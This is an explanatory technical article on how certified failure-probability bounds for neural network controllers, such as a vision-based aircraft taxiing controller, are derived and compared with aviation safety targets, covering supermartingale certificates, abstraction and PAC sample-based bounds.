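# Interpreting certified failure probabilities against engineering safety targets

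## What the certificate claims and what the safety target asks

A certified failure probability is a proven upper limit on the chance that a machine, in a mathematical model of its behaviour, enters a state its designers have declared unsafe. Specialists in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems instead of testing for them, now compute such limits for machines controlled by neural networks. Safety engineers set limits in advance as requirements. The best known, from civil aviation, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Checking whether a certified probability meets such a requirement takes several steps, because the two figures refer to different events over different lengths of time.

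### A controller in a loop

A neural controller is a neural network that chooses the actions of a physical system. Sensors measure the system's state, the network turns the measurement into an action, the action changes the state, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, write one turn of it as

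xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ), where uₜ = π(xₜ).

Here xₜ is the state at step t (position, speed, heading and so on), π is the controller, uₜ is the action it picks, and f is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state. ωₜ is a random disturbance, such as a gust or a bad camera frame, drawn anew at each step from a probability distribution that the modeller specifies. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines a neural network controlled system without disturbances, so the starting state determines the whole run and no probabilities are involved.

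The modeller then defines sets of states. Runs begin in the starting set, the unsafe set contains the states that count as failure, and many problems add a goal set that the system should reach. A reach-avoid property requires the system to reach the goal set without first entering the unsafe set. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a warehouse with slippery floors that has to travel from near the centre of one room to near the centre of the next without hitting a wall, and does so with probability at least 0.88. A guarantee of this kind does not cover what the system does after it reaches the goal. If there is no goal set, the system only has to stay out of the unsafe set, often for a fixed number of steps called the horizon. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the horizon.

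A certificate is a mathematical object whose checked properties prove a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour in the model. That bound, 0.88 for example, is the certified probability. The certificate is often a function that assigns a number to every state. Roughly, the number tends to fall as the system runs, and it would have to rise a long way before the system could enter the unsafe set.

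### The taxi controller

Suppose a neural controller keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway, acting 10 times a second. A verification team has certified that it stays safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps, or 10 seconds. The aircraft taxis for 10 minutes per flight and flies for 2 hours on average.

These numbers are invented, but the machine has a real counterpart in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). TaxiNet uses a camera image of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

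Academic verifiers often use a small version of the same problem. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sets it out for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 m/s down a runway at Grant County International Airport. The state has two parts, the sideways distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. At each step of length Δt they change by

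p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, L the distance between the front and rear wheels, and φ the steering angle. The controller sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the network's estimates of p and θ, so an aircraft that has drifted to one side steers back towards the other. The problem is still in use. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the same two state variables and the same steering law. A version of the controller is also among the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). There a second network, which generates runway images, takes the place of the camera, and the two networks form one.

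### Reading the certificate

In the claim "safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps", "safe" means staying outside the unsafe set of a particular model. For the small taxi problem, that model consists of the two equations above and a stand-in for the camera, since nobody can write down an equation for what a runway looks like. If the stand-in is an image generator, a proof about the loop applies only to generated images.

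In a certificate, "with probability" refers to the disturbances, so its meaning depends on the distribution the modeller chose. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for verification by sampling, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of the image that TaxiNet receives. Păsăreanu and colleagues counted how often TaxiNet output one position or heading when another was correct, using 11,108 images from their industrial partner, and used those frequencies as the probabilities in their model. A 0.99 under pixel noise would not mean the same as a 0.99 under the counted errors, even though the task is the same.

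Starting states matter as much. The guarantee that Žikelić and colleagues define holds for each state in the starting set separately, so the certified figure must be true for the worst start, not just the average one. A smaller starting set can therefore give a higher figure, as it does for the bound in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026). There is no guarantee for starts outside the set. Studies choose quite different starts. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the aircraft on the centreline, heading straight, while *SAVER* starts it 5 m off the centreline with its heading off by 10 degrees.

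The 0.99 probability applies to the whole 100-step run. Its complement, 0.01, is an upper bound on the chance that the system leaves the safe set during those steps. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) calls this chance the K-step exit probability, where K is the number of steps. If 0.99 were instead the chance of staying safe at each step, independently of the others, the system would get through all 100 steps only about 37 percent of the time.

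The length of time the bound covers also depends on the step length, which is a modelling choice. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), earlier work on the taxi problem assumed a controller running once a second. A bound over 100 steps would cover 100 seconds at that rate, but only the first 10 seconds at ten steps a second.

"At least" makes the figure a bound rather than an estimate. The proof shows that the taxi controller fails in no more than one episode out of a hundred in the model, where the true figure may be one in a million, or zero. Verifiers settle for a bound because the exact probability is hard to obtain. As *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) explains, calculating it requires solving the system's random equations of motion and following the trajectories through time. The bound they reach depends partly on the method.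 On a pendulum-balancing task, Žikelić and colleagues certified a bound of 92.1 percent, while a simple extension of an earlier technique reached 47.9 percent. The two methods may have produced different controllers, so the proofs may not account for all of the difference.

### Reading the target

"At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours" is also shorthand. The current American wording is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on how makers of transport aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough. The rule behind it requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which corresponds to an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less.

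That average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur on all aircraft of the type over the fleet's whole life, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers work out the probability of the condition on a typical flight of average length and divide it by that length in hours. For conditions that can arise only in one phase, such as taxiing, a separate rule stops engineers from averaging the risk over the whole flight.

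A "catastrophic" effect means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is the most severe class, and milder effects have looser limits.

"Failure" needs the most care. The FAA uses it to mean that a component stops working as intended. The safety target limits failure conditions, which are hazardous effects on the aircraft, its occupants or other people. One or more failures can cause such an effect, as can errors, including mistakes in the requirements or the design. If a neural network runs exactly as trained but steers the aircraft off the taxiway, that looks more like a design error than a component failure, but its effect can still count as a failure condition. The rule covers taxiing whenever the aircraft is in service, and it also protects ground crew.

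The figure applies to each failure condition separately, not to the accident rate of the aircraft as a whole. A calculation that meets it is not sufficient, because the FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. A low probability alone does not exempt a failure from that requirement.

### What the assessor has to bridge

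The most obvious mismatch is the unit of time. The certificate's figure of 0.01 covers ten seconds of taxiing, while the target of 10⁻⁹ is per hour of flight, averaged over flights in which the controller works for only ten minutes. An assessor can't meaningfully compare the two numbers until both refer to the same amount of exposure.

In a certificate, failure is whatever the unsafe set contains, and studies of the taxi problem define that set differently. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for TaxiNet to track the centreline to within 1.5 m, which the researchers tested in simulated runs of 30 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the taxiway's dimensions and counted a failure when the aircraft was more than 8 m from the line or had turned by more than 35 degrees. *SAVER* tested whether the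 aircraft would be within 1 m of the line after taxiing 100 m, and with noisy images the likelihood of this was below 90 percent.

That last result would not usually be called a catastrophe. Leaving the pavement at 5 m/s, about the speed of a cyclist, could damage an aircraft, but whether two people die depends on what lies beyond the edge. Two certificates could both give a figure of 0.99, one for a 1.5 m limit and the other for an 8 m limit, and provide quite different evidence about whether the system meets the safety target.

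A certificate may also cover only one component, while the target covers the whole system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) analyses an autonomous taxiing function and treats the position sensor's accuracy as a component property, and staying on the runway as a safety property of the system. The numbers at the two levels can differ widely. When Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted sideways positions into five bands, TaxiNet picked the right band for only 62 percent of the images. That is not the chance of staying on the taxiway, because the controller gets a new image at the next step and can correct itself.

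A certificate for the closed loop is closer to what the safety target requires, but it still does not cover the whole aircraft. Asaadi and colleagues also count rolling off the end of a runway as an excursion, which a certificate about sideways distance does not address. The certificate also does not cover brakes, tyres or a failed camera unless the modeller included them.

The model may also be wrong about the world. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the kinds of image the network receives do not change over time and that the data set represents them. Rain or a dirty lens could violate either assumption. For the warehouse robot, Lutz and colleagues calculate that if the floor changes in some unknown way in one room off the robot's route, the best figure the old certificate still supports falls from 0.88 to 0.70. They also know which room has changed, whereas an airport operator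 might lack equivalent information. The FAA's target, by contrast, concerns aircraft in service, and the FAA warns in its circular that any analysis is "only as accurate as the assumptions, data, and analytical techniques it uses".

Finally, some figures that look like proved probabilities are based on samples. Žikelić and colleagues deduce their bound from the given dynamics, controller and disturbance distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities in their model from images, so they also computed confidence intervals for the chance of failure, and could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* starts from a finite number of recorded disturbances from an unknown distribution.

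A certified bound on failure probability also needs a confidence, which is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the computed bound is true. The FAA's circular gives no confidence for its 10⁻⁹ figure and advises only that engineers allow for uncertainty conservatively.

### The order of work

In the FAA's outline, a safety assessment starts with the aircraft. Engineers define the system and its functions, identify and classify the failure conditions, and choose how to show compliance before they analyse probabilities. Someone with a certificate starts instead with a probability for one function and has to work up to the aircraft.

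The assessor first reads the certificate for its model, starting set, noise, horizon and unsafe set, and checks whether the figure is a proved probability or comes with a confidence level. The assessor then identifies the target, which depends on the worst effect the controller could credibly cause, matches the unsafe set to this hazard, and decides how much of the allowed probability the controller may use (its failure budget). Converting ten seconds of taxiing into flight hours and measuring the gap is worthwhile only after these steps. If the certificate falls short, the assessor has to judge how much of the gap a monitor with a backup controller could close. Doubt about the model can widen the gap again, and the assessor still has to find out what test evidence can add and what regulators will accept for a component that learned its behaviour from data.

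## How a certificate arrives at its probability

Most certificates for neural controllers use an old argument about gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with one pound, never goes into debt, and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The chance of ever holding 100 pounds is then at most one in a hundred, because a higher chance would raise the gambler's average holding above one pound. In a certificate, a function of the system's state replaces the money, and entering the unsafe set corresponds to reaching 100 pounds.

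### The supermartingale bound

Call the function V. Žikelić and colleagues require four things of it:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 everywhere in the starting set.
- V is at least b everywhere in the unsafe set.
- From any state outside the goal set where V is still below b, the expected value of V after one more step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount ε.

The expectation is taken over the random disturbance. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given the present state, is never above its present value. The term ε is used to prove that the system reaches the goal. It can be zero, and the goal set empty, if the proof only needs to show that the system stays out of the unsafe set.

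In that simpler case the probability follows in a few lines. Start many runs of the model from one state in the starting set, so that V begins at 1 or less in all of them. In each run, follow V until it first reaches b, and from then on hold it at the value it had at that moment. Before that moment no step raises V on average, and afterwards V does not move, so the average over all runs is still at most 1 after any number of steps. Let q be the fraction of runs in which V has reached b. Those runs contribute at least q × b to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, because V is never negative. Hence q × b ≤ 1, and

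probability of ever entering the unsafe set ≤ 1/b.

Mathematicians know this result as Ville's inequality. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a short formal proof.

For the taxi controller, b = 100 gives a failure bound of 0.01. V would be at most 1 near the centreline and at least 100 beyond the edge of the taxiway. A bound of 10⁻⁹ needs b = 10⁹, so V has to increase by nine orders of magnitude over the same few metres. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the certified probability as 1 − α/β, where α is the ceiling on V in the starting set and β is the floor in the unsafe set. Rescaling V does not help, because the probability depends only on the ratio. Dividing V by a billion would put it at 10⁻⁹ on the centreline and 1 at the edge, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

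The bound 1/b does not depend on the number of steps, so it covers runs of any length. Many systems cannot satisfy a bound this strong. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that if Gaussian noise acts directly on the state, every step carries some chance of an arbitrarily large jump, and the probability of staying inside a bounded safe set over an unlimited run is zero. In an example from Cosner and colleagues, even the best possible controller fails with a probability of about 30 percent at every step. For systems like these, the verifier has to limit the guarantee to a finite number of steps.

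### Letting V rise a little at each step

With a fixed horizon of N steps, the last condition can be weakened to let the expected value of V rise by at most c per step. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most work on verifying stochastic systems with barrier certificates (another name for functions like V) uses this form.

The proof reuses Ville's inequality. Add to V an allowance of c for each step that remains. At every step V gains at most c on average and the allowance shrinks by c, so the sum is a supermartingale. It starts at V(x₀) + cN, and it is never below V, so it reaches b whenever V does. Therefore

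probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps ≤ (V(x₀) + cN)/b.

If the taxi certificate has b = 100, a starting value of 0.5 and c = 0.005, the bound over 100 steps is (0.5 + 0.5)/100, or 0.01. Over the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute taxi, the same function gives (0.5 + 30)/100, or about 0.31. Because c is added at every step and the starting value only once, c soon accounts for most of the bound.

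A small failure target therefore requires a very small c. If V is scaled so that the unsafe level is 1, a failure bound of 10⁻⁹ over those 6,000 steps requires c to be at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, even when V starts at zero.

A V that is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 everywhere else gives a poor bound, because c is then the chance of failing in a single step from the worst safe state. That state lies right at the boundary, where the chance may be one half, which makes the bound useless after two steps. A good V rises gradually towards the unsafe set, which makes its starting value higher but c smaller. Laurenti and Lahijanian attribute most of the pessimism in these bounds to using one constant, fixed by the worst state, for all states and all steps, including states the system hardly ever visits.

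### Dividing the state space into cells

A third method doesn't use V and instead approximates the exact probability. The exact calculation would work backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, the danger of a state is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With one step left, it is the average danger of the states that might come next, and so on back to the start. Nobody can do this exactly for a continuous system because it has infinitely many states.

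Abstraction replaces the states with a finite number of cells. For each pair of cells, the verifier computes the lowest and highest probability of moving from one to the other in a single step, over all points in the first cell. If the controller's actions have not yet been chosen, the result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which the probability that an action leads to a given cell is known only to within a range. The result is an interval Markov chain if the controller is fixed.

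The backward calculation then uses the worst case within the probability ranges. Suppose that from cell A the system enters the unsafe set with probability between 0 and 0.001, cell B with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and cell C with probability between 0.6 and 0.95. Let the danger of B be 0.01 and that of C zero. The verifier assigns each destination as much probability as the ranges allow, starting with the most dangerous, so the unsafe set gets 0.001, B gets 0.3 and C gets the remaining 0.699. The danger of A is therefore 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.004, whereas the most favourable split would give 0.001.

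That gap grows with the horizon. The verifier uses the 0.004 as an input to the next step back and again picks the worst split, although no real run sits at the worst point of its cell at every step. An older variant represents each cell by one point and adds an error term, which generally grows in proportion to the number of steps. Žikelić and colleagues note that a verifier needs a larger finite model to keep the total error down over a longer horizon. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The taxi problem has only two, but a grid of 2 cm by 0.1 degrees over a strip 16 m wide and 70 degrees of heading has 560,000 cells, and the verifier must solve a small optimisation problem for each cell at each of the 100 steps.

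Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the two approaches on a simple system, a single number that changes at each step by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The number starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps.

| Method | Certified probability of safety | Implied failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| V as a polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 | 0.173 |
| V as a polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 | 0.161 |
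| V as a neural network | 0.802 | 0.198 |
| Interval cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 | 0.249 |
| Interval cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| True value | 0.9884 | 0.012 |

The best V overstates the failure probability by a factor of about 14, and raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 16 barely changes that factor. Finer cells bring the abstraction to within about a factor of two of the true value. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the abstraction converges to the true value as the cells shrink, a guarantee the additive bound lacks.

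Abstraction can also give an upper bound on the probability of safety, by running the calculation with the most favourable splits. If the taxi controller had a lower bound of 0.99 and an upper bound of 0.995, its failure probability in the model would be at least 0.005. An assessor would then know that at least half of the certified 0.01 was real risk in the model, which a better proof could not remove.

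### Training and checking a neural V

For a system with a neural controller, V can rarely be written by hand, so a program called the learner trains a second neural network to serve as V. The learner adjusts this network until it roughly meets the conditions on a sample of states. Another program, the verifier, then tries to prove the conditions for every state and sends the states where they fail back to the learner as new training examples. The loop ends with a proof or a timeout, and a timeout does not show that the controller is unsafe.

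The learner often changes the controller too. Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify three poorly trained controllers without changing them, and all three attempts failed. When the learner could also adjust the controller, two of the three attempts succeeded. The certificate then applies to the adjusted controller, so an assessor has to check that this is the controller on the aircraft.

The verifier covers the state space with a grid. It bounds V over each cell using interval bound propagation, which feeds the cell into the network as a range of inputs and computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. These bounds are enough to check the conditions on the starting set and the unsafe set. To bound the expected next value of V, the verifier also divides the noise into cells, takes the highest V that each noise cell could lead to, and averages these values, weighted by the probability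 of each noise cell.

Even so, it makes this last calculation only at the centre of each cell of states. To extend the result to the rest of the cell it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change: a function with a Lipschitz constant of 5 changes by at most 5 for each unit of distance. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, check at every cell that

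expected next V from the centre < lowest V in the cell − τK,

where τ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the cell. K combines the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller.

This check takes much more computation as b grows. In the sideways direction alone, the aircraft starts 8 m from the unsafe set. For b = 100, V has to rise from 1 to 100 over those 8 m, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 99/8, or about 12 per metre. V is at most 1 in the starting set, and its expected next value cannot be negative, so τK has to be less than 1. In the taxi problem, K is at least as large as V's Lipschitz constant, which limits τ to about 8 cm. For b = 10⁹, the same limit is 8 nanometres.

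*Training with Hard Constraints* describes a method that includes the worst-case bounds over every cell in the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so the method does not use a separate verifier. To keep the number of cells manageable, it splits only those with the largest violations and occasionally merges neighbouring cells. It works for systems with up to about five state variables.

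### Where the proof loses ground

Slack, the distance between the certified bound and the true failure probability in the model, has several sources. One is the Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest one for a neural network is computationally intractable, so verifiers use an upper limit instead. The simplest method multiplies the limits for each layer, as if the worst case occurred in all of them at once. On a tiny example network, Badings and colleagues get a limit of 10 this way, 6 after weighting the neurons by how much they affect the output, and 4 after a further refinement.

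Interval propagation loses information about how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic that treats the two terms separately returns a range from −1 to 1. These losses accumulate across the layers of a deep network, and the usual remedy is to use smaller cells.

One function has to cover all starting states, so the figure of 1/b assumes V = 1 at the start. At a particular starting state x₀, V may be lower, and Ville's inequality then bounds the failure probability by V(x₀)/b. With b = 100 and V(x₀) = 0.2, the bound is 0.002 instead of 0.01. Calculating this tighter bound requires the function itself as well as the headline figure.

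Ville's inequality also adds slack. It is exact only if the average value of V stays constant, V hits b exactly in the runs that fail, and V decays to zero in all the others. In real systems, V overshoots b or settles at some moderate value.

All of this slack leaves the bound true. Numerical error is more serious because it can make the bound false. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant digits, and evaluating a network with three layers of 128 neurons takes tens of thousands of multiplications, each with a small rounding error. If V is close to 1 and c may be no more than 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, the accumulated error can be a noticeable fraction of c. With 32-bit numbers the check is meaningless, because a single rounding error near 1 is hundreds of thousands of times larger than c. Badings and colleagues wrote their verifier with JAX, a numerical library that uses 32-bit numbers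 by default, so it matters which precision they used. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards avoids the problem but adds more slack.

Polynomial certificates raise a similar issue. Verifiers find them by sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Common solvers stop once the constraints hold to within roughly 10⁻⁸, which is far too coarse for a c of 10⁻¹³. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) acknowledges past concerns about the validity of such solutions and points to more stable solvers and to methods that check a solution afterwards. Some logic-based solvers also work to a tolerance, but their known problem is that they can produce false counterexamples, as *Training with Hard Constraints* reports. These waste training time but do not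 undermine a proof.

### Ways to a smaller number

Since the steepness of V causes much of the difficulty, Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V. Call it L. It has to be at most 0 on the starting set and at least ln b on the unsafe set, and the condition on the expected value becomes

ln E[exp(L at the next step)] ≤ L now − ε.

Taking the exponential of L gives an ordinary certificate, so the old proof still applies. But L has a much smaller range. For b = 10⁹ it has to rise only to 20.7, so its Lipschitz constant over the 8 m of taxiway can be as low as 2.6 per metre instead of 125 million.

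The gain comes from how each check bounds errors within a cell. To account for points away from the cell's centre, the ordinary check adds a fixed amount to the expected value, based on where V is steepest. The logarithmic check instead multiplies the expected value by a factor close to 1. Badings and colleagues give an example with a target of 0.9999 and a cell where the ordinary V is about 148. The ordinary check would require an expected next value below −52, which is impossible because V is never negative. The logarithmic check requires a value below 145.5. The ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension to allow a value that high.

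The average inside the logarithm gives extra weight to rare, large jumps, which makes the condition on the expected value harder to meet. In the experiments, the gain was much larger than this drawback, and the method proved probabilities up to 0.999999. Reaching a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would raise the required height of L only from 13.8 to 20.7. However, the method assumes that the noise has a strict upper limit.

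Cosner and colleagues also work with exponentials, but on the side of the inequality. They replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which takes into account how much the system can vary in one step. Let h be the distance to the edge of the taxiway, 8 m at the start. Suppose that the expected distance after each step is at least 0.99 times the present one, that the actual distance never falls more than δ = 0.1 m short of the expected one, and that its standard deviation per step is at most σ = 0.05 m. For K steps the bound is

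(ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) × e^λ, with λ = 0.99ᴷ × 8/δ and ξ² = Kσ²/δ².

With K = 100, λ is 29.3, ξ² is 25, and the failure bound is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Ville's inequality gives a bound of 0.63 from the same facts. A worst-case analysis that assumes the full shortfall of 0.1 m at every step could not rule out an excursion. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a limit on single-step surprises can tighten the bound. That limit is also an assumption about the noise.

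Another improvement is to let the certificate change with time. A position one metre from the edge is more dangerous with 100 steps to go than with one, and a single fixed V cannot reflect that. Mazouz and colleagues use a different function for each number of remaining steps, each with its own slack, and subtract the sum of the slacks from the certified probability. Suppose a certificate needs a slack of 10⁻⁴ in ten of the 100 steps and only 10⁻⁶ in the other 90. The total subtracted is about 0.0011, whereas a fixed certificate would use the largest slack at every step and subtract 0.01. The time-varying method requires solving a larger optimisation problem, which they do for polynomial dynamics.

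Discrete-time certificates cover the system only at the control steps. Neustroev and colleagues address this by replacing the expected value of V after one step with its expected rate of change at each instant. They also show why a proof for a discrete model does not carry over to continuous time, using an example in which a discrete system and its continuous counterpart settle towards zero at different rates, 0.69 and 0.5. But a continuous-time model usually assumes a controller that reacts without delay, and the taxi controller acts only ten times a second. At 5 m/s, with the heading off by at most 35 degrees, the aircraft moves less than 30 cm sideways between steps, so extending the unsafe set inward by 30 cm would let a discrete-time certificate cover that movement.

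### A worst-case proof plus a tail

The most direct way to certify a very small failure probability is to split the noise into a part the proof covers and a part it ignores. An analyst chooses a limit on the disturbance and proves, without using probabilities, that the controller stays safe as long as no disturbance exceeds the limit. The system can then fail only if at least one disturbance exceeds it, and the probability of that is at most the number of steps times the probability of exceeding the limit in a single step.

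At 10 steps per second, there are 36,000 steps in an hour. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, the chance that a disturbance exceeds the limit must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. If the noise is Gaussian, the limit must be about 7.6 standard deviations. That may be feasible for a controller with enough margin, and the proof doesn't require any of the steep functions or tiny tolerances described above.

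Limiting every disturbance is overly conservative, however, because it guards against a run in which the worst gust comes from the same side at each step. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) proposes a tighter bound for noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It computes a distance such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random run stays within that distance of the run that would occur without noise. The verifier then shrinks the safe set by that distance and proves that the noise-free run stays inside the smaller set. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) takes the same approach and notes that any verification method for deterministic systems can be used for this last step. With tails this light, the distance grows roughly with the square root of ln(1/δ), so reducing δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ about doubles it.

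In either version, the small number comes from the assumed tail, which recordings can hardly confirm. The TaxiNet data had 11,108 images. Among that many independent Gaussian errors, the largest would typically lie about four standard deviations from the mean, so such a data set gives no direct evidence about errors at 7.6 standard deviations. If one step in a million had noise five times as strong as usual, perhaps from glare on the lens, it would take about 28 hours of recorded taxiing to expect even one such step. Yet these steps alone would break the limit with a probability of nearly 0.005 per hour, more than four million times the target.

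The same question applies to certificates with no tail term. Badings and colleagues assume bounded noise, and Žikelić and colleagues use triangular noise, which is also bounded, in one of their test problems. If the taxi certificate assumed noise cut off at four standard deviations and the real noise were Gaussian, the chance of exceeding the cut-off during 100 steps would be about 0.006. Adding this to the certified bound of 0.01 would give a failure bound of about 0.016 for the real noise.

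### What to read off a certificate

Before using the number, an assessor should be able to answer these questions from the certificate and the files behind it.

- Which theorem turns the function into a probability, and does the system meet its assumptions? Published theorems can be wrong. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan, "Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold".
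- Is the bound of the form 1/b, which covers any number of steps, or does it include a term for each step? In the second case, what are c and the horizon, and how long is a step in seconds?
- Does the guarantee end when the system reaches a goal set?
- What values does V take at the starting states that matter in service, and how far below the ceiling for the whole starting set are they?
- Does the noise in the model have a strict limit? If so, who has estimated the probability of exceeding it, and has anyone added that to the failure bound?
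- Did the verifier check every cell, or only a sample of states?
- What precision and solver tolerance did the computation use, and how do they compare with the smallest margin in the proof?
- Is the certified controller, down to its final weights, the one that will run on the aircraft?
- Is there an upper bound on safety, so that slack in the proof can be told apart from real risk?
- Is the function V itself available? Lutz and colleagues need its lowest value in the region where the dynamics may have changed. If that value is m, and m is at least 1, the old certificate still supports a probability of 1 − 1/m, or the original figure if that is lower. For their warehouse robot, m was about 3.3, which is where the reduced figure of 0.70 comes from.

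## Telling confidence from probability in bounds based on samples

A supermartingale proof averages over the disturbances, so it needs their probability distribution. Often nobody knows that distribution, and the verification team has only recordings or simulated runs. A bound computed from such samples has the form "with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most ε". Researchers call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε. Many papers write δ instead of β.

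### What ε and β are probabilities of

ε is about future runs. For a given controller, starting state and noise, the chance of failure is some fixed number p that nobody knows, and ε is a ceiling on it. β is about the data. If the team threw away its recordings, collected new ones and computed the bound again, it would get a different result, and at most a fraction β of such repetitions would give a false bound.

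People often confuse confidence with probability. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) certify with 99.9 percent confidence that a test system stays safe for five steps with probability at least 0.9509. Someone who remembers only the 99.9 percent will think the system is 99.9 percent safe, when the bound allows almost one five-step run in twenty to fail.

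The confidence 1 − β is also different from the probability that this particular controller meets the bound. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain the difference. In the classical sense, 95 percent confidence means that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing all the tests. In the Bayesian sense, it is the probability the assessor assigns to the software meeting the bound after seeing the tests, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If a supplier only ever built controllers slightly worse than the bound, about one in twenty would pass a classical 95 percent test, and all of those would still be worse than the bound.

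### Why β has to be small too

An assessor who wants a single number can average over the draw of the data. With probability at most β, the data mislead the team into certifying a system that breaks the bound, and that system might fail every time. Otherwise, a certified system fails with probability at most ε. Therefore

probability that the team certifies the system and its next run fails ≤ ε + β.

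With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, β adds little to the sum. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the same β is a thousand times larger than ε. At 99.9 percent confidence, which is common in research papers, β is 0.001, so the sum can't fall below 0.001 however small ε becomes. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, call for an equally formal treatment of an expert's doubt about a claim.

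The sum ε + β is pessimistic for a simple test of one fixed controller, because a controller that fails often is unlikely to pass. If the controller fails each run independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n runs and fails the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,375, this is at most 0.00027 for any p. But an assessor who has only ε and β cannot tell how bad the system could be when the bound is false, and so has to add them.

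β also accumulates when an analysis combines several bounds. If a team computes 100 bounds, each with β = 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 10⁻⁴. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, criticise an earlier method for using the same confidence parameter at several stages of inference without dividing it among them.

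### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose the team runs the taxi controller n times and it never fails. If its true failure probability were above ε, the chance of n safe runs in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The team can therefore claim the bound ε with confidence 1 − β once that quantity is no more than β, which requires

n ≥ ln(β)/ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, n is 1,375. At ten seconds per run, that is less than four hours of taxiing. The table gives the number of failure-free runs for other values.

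| Failure bound ε | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 69,000 | 138,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 13.8 billion |

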